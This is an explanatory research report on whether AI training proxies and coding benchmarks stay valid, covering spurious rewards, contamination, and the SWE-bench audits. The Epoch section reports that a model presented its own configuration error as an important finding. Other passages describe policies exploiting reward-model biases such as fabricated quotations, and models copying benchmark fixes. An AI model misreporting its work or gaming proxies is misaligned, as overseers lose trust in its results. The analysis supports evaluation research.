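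The effects on quality were small and mixed. An automated judge compared the answers chosen with and without the correction, adjusting for length. The corrected choices won significantly less than half the time for two reward models (48.7% and 48.2%) and significantly more for two others (50.4% and 51.2%). On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model and changed by less than one percentage point for the rest.

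A developer could have found the correlation within prompts by grouping the audit data by prompt, without optimizing anything. But that correlation would not have predicted the results, since the reward model with the strongest remaining correlation, −0.228, was one of the two that improved.

The other correction, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. On AlpacaEval, it weakened the correlation with length within prompts for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four. For the fifth, the corrected choices won only 46.2% of the time, the worst AlpacaEval result in the re-test. *One Bias After Another* reports that on unfamiliar data the method raised one reward model's correlation with length from 0.369 to 0.441. Lamparth and Fein also helped to develop this method, so an independent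 comparison would be useful.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. Many of the corrections may work well, but none of the works provided the evidence needed to establish that. In five, counting the two re-tested methods, the target fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported a better result on optimized outputs but did not measure enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the target. None of the 30 measured confidence on optimized outputs.

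### What the test requires

Someone has to list the features to watch, and they may miss some that aren't obvious. Wang and colleagues ran an automated search for biases in the reward model that Lamparth's group used for training. They found that it favoured triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from named officials, while a stronger model used as a judge penalised both. Such searches can add features to the list, but the policy may never learn to exploit a bias they find.

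Correlations between response features can also suggest what to monitor. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, which human raters also tend to reward. In the training experiment, though, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned its answer when a user pushed back.

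A longer list of features brings more false alarms. With 20 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. Averages can also hide changes that matter. If a model became more confident in its wrong answers and less confident in its right ones, its mean confidence might stay the same. The AUROC would show this change, but it is not one of the averages that define the five outcomes.

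The developer also has to decide which features are unwanted. Length is partly legitimate, and so is confidence when the answer is right. If the developer classes a feature as legitimate, no shift toward it will count as a substitution in the test, however large.

The test also needs gold labels on optimized outputs. TriviaQA has an answer key, so Lamparth's group needed another model only to check whether each answer matched it. Labels for open-ended advice, which has no answer key, have to come from people or from a judge that does not share the proxy's errors.

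Such labels take substantial resources to produce, and *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to ration them during training. An easily computed reward scores every output, and a stronger verifier checks only some. Each correction from the verifier is divided by the probability that the output would be checked, so a correction counts ten times if that probability was one in ten. On average, this gives the same correction as checking every output, although the estimate is noisier. Because these labels become part of the optimization, the final test needs a separate set.

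Even with good labels, a pass covers only the listed features. Lamparth and colleagues suggest reporting it as "no substitution within the measured panel". An unlisted feature would matter less if developers could measure the whole target, because the measurement would show any harm it did, but they usually measure only part of the target. In the length experiment, MMLU alone would not have shown the fall in TriviaQA accuracy, and neither test measured whether people preferred the shorter answers.

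## Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Training can improve the target even when the proxy has no validity, so a developer needs to compare training runs with and without the proxy to find out whether it contributed anything. The test of a length correction uses the same kind of comparison, between a run with the correction and a run without it.

The best-known example comes from mathematics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer to each problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with progressively worse rules. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, for 300 steps under each rule, then tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. The model had scored 49.4% on this test before training.

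| Reward | Which answers earn a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything at all in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

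The random reward has zero correlation with correctness, so it doesn't count as a proxy under Laidlaw's definition. Yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Giving the reward with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 worked about as well, though at different speeds.

Random rewards mostly left other model families, such as Llama (from Meta) and OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI), flat or made them worse, although correct rewards improved them. The gain also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which is newer than the models, every reward except the correct one changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

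### Clipping and existing habits

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws 16 answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. With random rewards, a good answer is as likely to score above the average as below it, so the updates should cancel out.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability has grown by 20%, clipping stops the update from raising it further. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach that limit, because it would be 1.02, but a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Common tokens therefore have more room to grow, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

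Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its answers, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did so 65% of the time, and it got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Shao's group forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence made the Llama and OLMo models worse, so writing code more often would not have helped them.

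The evidence that clipping strengthens the habit is weaker. When Shao's group disabled clipping, accuracy did not improve on average, but some runs still reached high scores. Two of their three methods for disabling it also cut the number of updates to an eighth. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, copied the main training settings and saw nearly the opposite, with accuracy often rising without clipping and sometimes falling with it.

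Chen's group also calculates that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than the runs that improved without clipping, because it only compares typical sizes. Under random rewards the ordinary signal averages out to about zero, but a bias from clipping would not, so even a small one could add up over hundreds of steps.

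### Memorized test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gain to contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the end of the question. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that training with random rewards teaches the answer format to the model, which then retrieves memorized answers.

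They then generated five- or ten-step arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained on those. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers ruined performance. This fits the contamination explanation, but the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They are long calculations with many decimal places, so a model that does well on word problems by choosing a better way to set them up has few choices to make. The 2025 AIME is a closer comparison, but it has only 30 questions.

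Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the trained model. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model assigns higher probability to a text. During Qwen's training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. They also copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, a layer at a time, to see which layers restored the right answers. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to it. Scaling certain neurons in these layers up or down raised or lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks.

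These interventions show that particular neurons affect the gain, but not that the gain consists of memorized answers. Yan's group treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include any question the model had learned to solve. Minerva Math, one of the two main benchmarks they treated as contaminated, may not be. They chose it because its scores changed so much under spurious rewards, but when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of each Minerva problem, the model completed only one of the 272. The model may have memorized the answers from differently worded copies, or the scores may have risen for another reason.

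### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. Suppose 8 of a model's 16 answers are correct. By their measure, replacing correct rewards with random ones reduces the encouragement given to the correct answers by 4 units on average. If 14 are correct, the reduction is only 1.75 units, so random rewards should harm a stronger model less.

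However, the formula does not explain why a model would improve. The encouragement from correct rewards would also have been 4 units in the first case and 1.75 in the second. Random rewards lose all of it in both cases, and the stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain. The theory does give a reason for the steadier training that Chen's group observed in strong models.

Their experiments are more informative. Random rewards improved QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. They did not produce similar gains in the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, even though it may be contaminated too. Contamination therefore does not guarantee a gain. It is less clear from these results whether a gain can occur without contamination, because QwQ-32B comes from the same team as the other Qwen models, and Chen's group report contamination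 on MATH-500 in both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher.

### Random rewards as a measure of latent ability

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that random rewards can raise scores without contamination. They tested checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2 on newly generated school-level arithmetic problems, whose answers the model could not have memorized. At the end of general pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly after the model began training on more specialized data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

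Mao's group then trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Chen's explanation depends on how many sampled answers are correct. That number was the same for both checkpoints, so something else about the later one must matter.

They propose using random rewards to measure latent ability, which is what a model could do after training but does not do yet. They prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the model cannot have learned the task from the reward. The proof doesn't cover choosing the best run by its test accuracy, which reintroduces that information, much as best-of-n does. In one condition, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. The averages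 are safer but erratic. Over twelve checkpoints from the later phase, they ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it seems unlikely that the model's latent ability changed that much between checkpoints.

The ability may also be shallow. In another experiment, Mao's group replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions, so training probably reinforced a way of answering. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

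*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, still describes the mechanism as contested. Contamination probably explains part of the gain on MATH-500, but the OLMo-2 results make it unlikely to explain all of it. It is also unclear how reliable the original gain is. Chen's group cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to the training algorithm and the way the models were evaluated.

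### The missing control

Whichever explanation is right, a rising gold score does not show that the proxy carries information about the target. Training can fix a model's answer format, strengthen a useful habit or bring out memorized answers, whatever the reward measures. Here the score rose even though the proxy's correlation with the target was zero. Choi's formula, in which the initial slope of the gold score reflects that correlation, does not cover this case because it assumes that outputs change only through selection for the proxy.

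Training on random rewards can make gold scores rise and then fall, which could be mistaken for a valid proxy breaking under optimization if only the gold scores are checked. When Chen's group trained the distilled Llama model this way without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 because the updates had become too large. Checking the proxy score would distinguish this case from a valid proxy that broke, because the average random reward stays at one half. That check would be less useful for the format reward, which can rise as the model learns to fill in the box.

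The missing control is a second training run with random proxy scores. The best way to get them is to shuffle the real scores among the answers to each problem, which keeps the number and spread of rewards the same but breaks their connection to the answers. Coin flips are a rougher substitute because the control run would learn from more groups than the real one. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all 16 rewards are equal, which happens often with correct rewards on very easy or very hard problems but only once in 32,768 groups with coin flips.

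The proxy's contribution is the difference between the two runs:

gain with the proxy − gain with the random proxy = 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points

By this measure, correct rewards contributed about a quarter of the gain that a developer would have credited to them. The format reward, which had seemed to add 13.8 points, did 7.6 points worse than the random reward.

Contamination makes even the 7.7-point difference unreliable. Suppose a model has memorized half the test and both runs improve its recall of those answers equally. On the other half, correct rewards add 20 points and random rewards add nothing. The difference over the whole test is then 10 points, half of what the proxy contributes on new problems. The difference could also overstate the proxy's contribution, because correct rewards favour memorized right answers and may improve recall of them more than random rewards do.

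The figure also depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, accuracy was 78.2% with correct rewards and 65.0% with random ones, a difference of 13.2 points. Random rewards took longer to raise accuracy. With 500 questions, the difference has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points, not counting variation between training runs.

### What the control assumes

Both runs must use the same starting model, data, prompt, algorithm and number of steps. The prompt alone can change accuracy substantially. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless placeholder text before each question, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, only two points below its score after training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that removing the official chat template also greatly improved the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning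 should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. An untrained model with a good prompt is therefore a useful third condition.

Subtracting the gains also assumes that training has the same general effects in both runs, which may not be true. Qwen's use of code kept rising under random rewards, but under correct rewards it rose and then declined as its answers in ordinary language improved.

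The test has to use problems that were not in the model's training data, which in practice means problems written or generated after those data were collected. Contamination also affects coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, so a random-reward run on them would need the same precaution.

Developers also need to repeat the comparison on several model families. Even a good proxy may appear to add little if the model improves under almost any reward, while the same proxy would get credit for the whole improvement on a model that gains nothing from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi found that of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

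Finally, each condition needs enough random seeds. In Mao's experiment with the later OLMo-2 checkpoint, four of eight runs with random rewards reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and these four accounted for the average gain. If half of all runs succeed, a developer who tries three seeds has a one-in-four chance of seeing all three succeed or all three fail.

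## SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case of a benchmark with both invalid test items and contamination. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes from a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) that a programmer later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code).

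A program then runs two sets of tests on the patch. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass. The proxy is the share of problems solved, and the target is the ability to do this kind of work on real software.

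OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix problems in the original SWE-bench, which had vague descriptions and some tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On 23 February, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the problems that models still failed had faulty tests or descriptions, and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

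### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82.

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. One task is to make a tool that draws diagrams of code take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for things that weren't in the description. One mathematical function had three bugs, which the original programmer fixed together. The description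 covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 82 flawed problems were invalid from release. A model that fails all of them can score at most 83.6% (418 of 500), and if it solves a share p of the sound problems, it scores 0.836 × p. The flaws did little harm while scores were low. A model that solved 40% of the sound problems would score 33% and one that solved 60% would score 50%, which is still a clear gap. But a model that scored 80.9% while failing all the flawed problems would have solved about 97% of the sound ones, leaving a better model almost no room to score higher.

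### Solutions the models had already seen

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one problem require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework, had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which a programmer making the change for the first time could not have known.

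OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the description, the tests and the reference fix, and could vary its questions over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much specific information each answer revealed. Another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in the worst cases. All three questioned models could reproduce parts of some problems or fixes.

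The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the fix. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the corrected code, including the line numbers. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines. They were in the project's public code beforehand, and any model attempting the problem can read them. Claude's example therefore shows that it had seen the project, but is weak evidence that it had seen the fix.

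Contamination also makes the flawed problems more damaging, because a memorized fix helps most when the problem description leaves something out. The 31 problems that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. That does not prove that the rise came from memorization, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems and a model can sometimes guess a name from a project's conventions. But a score of 80.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how many flawed problems it includes. The model solved about 97% of the sound problems if it includes none, but only about 89% if it includes 31.

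Flawed tests and contamination need different repairs. To fix the tests, developers can drop the flawed problems or rewrite their tests, then rescore every model. Dropping those problems would also remove the ones where memorization helps most, but models would still have memorized fixes for the others, so repairing contamination requires new problems.

Contamination counts as breakage under optimization pressure, but the evidence that the benchmark worked at first is weaker than the evidence about the flawed tests. The fixes were public before the benchmark existed, so the models of 2024 may have seen some of them too. OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal at first, but it tested only recent models for contamination. Running the same test on older models would help establish when the contamination began.

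### The same audit on SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing Pro's 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken.

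An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

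Unlike the published results for SWE-bench Verified, this audit has a category for tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Leaving these tasks out, the two reviews found 23–25% of tasks broken in other ways, close to the top of the independent estimate.

The best model nevertheless solved 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. The engineers labeled about 180 tasks as broken in ways that should make correct solutions fail, which leaves 551 others. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 of the 180. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the fixes, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. Since a model can evidently pass some tasks labeled broken, the 83.6% ceiling for SWE-bench Verified is also approximate.

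The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because of another leak, in which some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes to the code). A model can do this even if it saw none of the solutions in training. Removing the history from the test environment fixes the leak, but new tasks would have the same problem if their history were left in.

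Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual SWE-bench Pro tasks, so outsiders cannot exclude the broken tasks and recalculate scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Developers already disclose some of this. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a SWE-bench Pro score and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

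### What item audits and contamination checks assume

An item audit relies on reviewers being able to tell a flawed problem from a hard one. The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro started from the same 286 tasks, but their counts of broken tasks differed by 49, so the distinction depends a good deal on judgement. The engineers also saw the reference fix, which can make an unstated requirement look more obvious than it was.

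OpenAI audited only the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 often failed. Tests that accept wrong patches make a problem easier, so most problems with such tests would be among the 362 that weren't audited. The audit could therefore show that bad tests made scores too low, but it could hardly show that they made scores too high. The 59.4% rate of flawed problems also applies only to the audited ones. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%.

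Reviewing a random sample of the remaining problems, including those with patches that passed, would fill much of this gap. If engineers reviewed 60 and found no flaws, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of the remaining problems were flawed.

A contamination check based on recitation assumes that a model will recite what it has memorized if given the right prompt. A model may fail to recite a fix but still write it more easily because the fix was in its training data, so a clean result is weak evidence that there was no contamination. A positive result shows exposure but doesn't show how much it raised the score. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but widely discussed problems may be both easier and more likely to appear in training data.

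The same objection applies to checks that compare test items with training data. Ganhotra cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found in 2024 that, on two older coding benchmarks, models did far better on the items that most resembled their training data. Some of that gap could come from memorization and some from common kinds of problem being easier. Newly written tests avoid this objection if they are as hard as the original ones, which is not easy to arrange.

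### Construct validity

Even with perfect tests and no contamination, a benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests. Whether it does is a question of construct validity, which psychologists developed for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) lists the parts of construct validity, four of which are especially useful here.

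| Part | General question | Question for SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the items cover all the important aspects of the target? | Do short fixes to 12 Python projects represent software engineering? |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other tests of the same thing? | Do models that score well also do well on other coding tests? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the score differ from tests of other things? | Does it measure more than memory of public code? |
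| Criterion validity | Does the score agree with an outside standard? | Would the projects' maintainers accept the patches? |

Initial validity is closest to criterion validity. The other parts of validity help when gold labels are scarce, but they can mislead. For example, two contaminated benchmarks may agree closely.

Bean's group had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. The reviewers found weaknesses in almost all the articles. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Just over half the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity.

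Some of these figures depend on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covered only what the articles reported, so a benchmark with no reported evidence of validity may still be a good one. SWE-bench Verified is more realistic than most benchmarks because its problems come from real projects, but it still had bad tests.

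### Estimating ability from many benchmarks

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to estimate abilities from many benchmarks at once, so that the faults of any one matter less. Psychologists do this with latent factor models, which explain the correlations between test scores by a few underlying abilities plus measurement error. For example, if language models that do well on one reasoning test also do well on the others, a factor model attributes this to a shared ability.

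With language models, the main factor tends to be a stand-in for size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Computer scientists have an alternative that compresses benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict performance on new tasks. It ignores measurement error, so it can treat the quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities. Kearns combines the two approaches. In simplified form:

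ability = a × model size + other differences between models

score = b × ability + measurement error

Here a and b are constants estimated from the data. The first line accounts for size separately, and the second keeps a benchmark's errors out of the ability estimate. Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to public leaderboard results. The combined model fitted better than the factor model on measures that penalize complexity, and it predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

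Kearns argues that many imperfect benchmarks should together give a better estimate than one. The improvement depends on whether their errors are independent. Averaging ten benchmarks with equally large, independent errors reduces the error variance to 10% of a single benchmark's. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%. Contamination can easily produce such correlations, because developers train on public data that may contain many benchmarks. The combined estimate would then include some of the shared memorization as well as ability, so combining benchmarks can't replace an outside standard.

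### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

A natural outside standard for SWE-bench Verified is whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a patch into a project's code.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

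The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24.2 percentage points below the automated score on average (standard error 2.7). Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The diagnosis depends on why the patches were rejected. Some did not resolve the issue or broke other code, so the tests had accepted wrong solutions. OpenAI's audit of failed problems would mostly have missed these cases. Other patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those are failures of the benchmark only if the target includes writing code that a maintainer would accept. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise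 their patches after review.

METR and OpenAI asked different questions about tests that reject good work, so their results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR had maintainers review patches that failed the tests to see whether any were good enough to merge, and they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. A patch can fail an unfair test and still be unacceptable for other reasons. The samples also differed, since METR covered three projects and did not select issues for being hard.

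If the benchmark had been breaking under optimization, the gap should have grown with newer models. METR estimated that it widened by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Even if the gap between passing and accepted patches really did widen in percentage points, that would not show that the benchmark was breaking. The oldest model in the study passed the tests on 32% of the issues and the newest on 66%. If maintainers had accepted the same share of passing patches from every model, the gap would have grown from about 14 points to 29 because more patches passed. That growth is about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR found. The test therefore seems more likely to have been too lenient from the start than to have become less valid.

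This does not rule out contamination. A model that remembers the original fix can write a patch that maintainers would accept, so we cannot tell from their review whether the model recalled the fix or worked it out. Detecting contamination would require new tasks as well as an outside standard.

### Benchmark scores and work at Epoch

The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the output by the standards they apply to employees, and the score is the share of those standards it meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%.

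An automated test could easily miss some of the faults. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under study. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would not have caught the error.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the comparison in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

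An overall tie can hide differences that the benchmarks did detect. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores for the previous pair of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The software score is therefore more useful to a developer choosing a model for programming. Some of the 17-point difference in November may also come from averaging over different skills.

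The October round also had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so a 17-point difference in the average is equivalent to less than two tasks going from complete failure to complete success. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing solved tasks makes sense for finding out what models still can't do, but it lowers the average, so scores from different rounds may not be comparable.

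Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, which would make the index a poor measure of Epoch's work from the start. They also suggest that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks, which would make the index a worse measure over time. Epoch could separate these explanations by giving the same tasks to older models and checking whether the index predicts their results better than those of newer models.

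## Rebuilt tests: ImageNet, GSM8K and school examinations

Another way to find out whether a benchmark has broken is to write a new test by the same procedure as the original and give the same models both. Old items may have leaked into training data, or developers may have spent years keeping whatever scored best on them, but nobody can have fitted a model to items that did not exist yet. If scores drop on the new test, either the models were fitted to the old items or the new items are harder. Comparing the drops across many models can often distinguish these explanations, which a single model's drop cannot do.

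### School tests with and without stakes

Education researchers made such comparisons long before AI developers did. They call a test high-stakes if schools, teachers or pupils are rewarded or penalized based on its results. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* defines score inflation as larger gains on high-stakes tests than on low-stakes ones.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district used one commercial test, which they call Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year after the switch, then recovered. In 1990, Koretz's group gave Test C to third-graders, and the median school scored about four months lower than it had on the identical test in 1986. Among pupils who took both tests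 in 1990, the median mathematics score was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. In reading, the gap was only four percentile points.

Koretz's group also gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with new questions written to the same specifications. Scores were within two percentile points of the district's own, though practice on the first test may have raised them slightly and a lack of incentive may have lowered them. A third group took a test that covered the same content as Test B in other formats, including open-ended questions. Koretz's group used pupils in two other districts to adjust for the harder formats, but the mathematics scores were still 15 percentile points lower. The pupils had apparently learned to answer a particular kind of question rather than memorized particular questions, so the parallel form alone would not have revealed the problem.

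*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the study doesn't identify the district or the tests. That makes the study hard to check, but researchers have found similar gaps elsewhere.

A test can support a conclusion before stakes are attached to it but not afterwards. Suppose a subject has ten topics and the test covers four. Pupils know 60% of every topic, so their score of 60% accurately reflects their knowledge of the subject. Then the school's reputation comes to depend on the score, and teachers move time to the tested topics. Pupils now know 80% of those four topics and 45% of the other six. Their score has risen by 20 points, but their knowledge of the whole subject has fallen from 60% to 59%. A new test with fresh questions on the same four topics would also give 80%. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey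 and Hamilton, 2001) argues that traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for gains made under high stakes.

Several states have shown the same pattern. Education Week (2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no stakes for schools. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test between 1994 and 1998, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Texas wrote new questions every year, but their format and content hardly changed.

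Klein's group also tested about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Across pupils, state mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.46 with another mathematics test. Across school averages, that correlation was only 0.02, while two tests without stakes had a correlation of 0.78. Texas judged schools by their scores, so pressure to raise scores should distort school averages the most. However, the schools were not a representative sample, and nobody had measured the correlation before Texas introduced the stakes.

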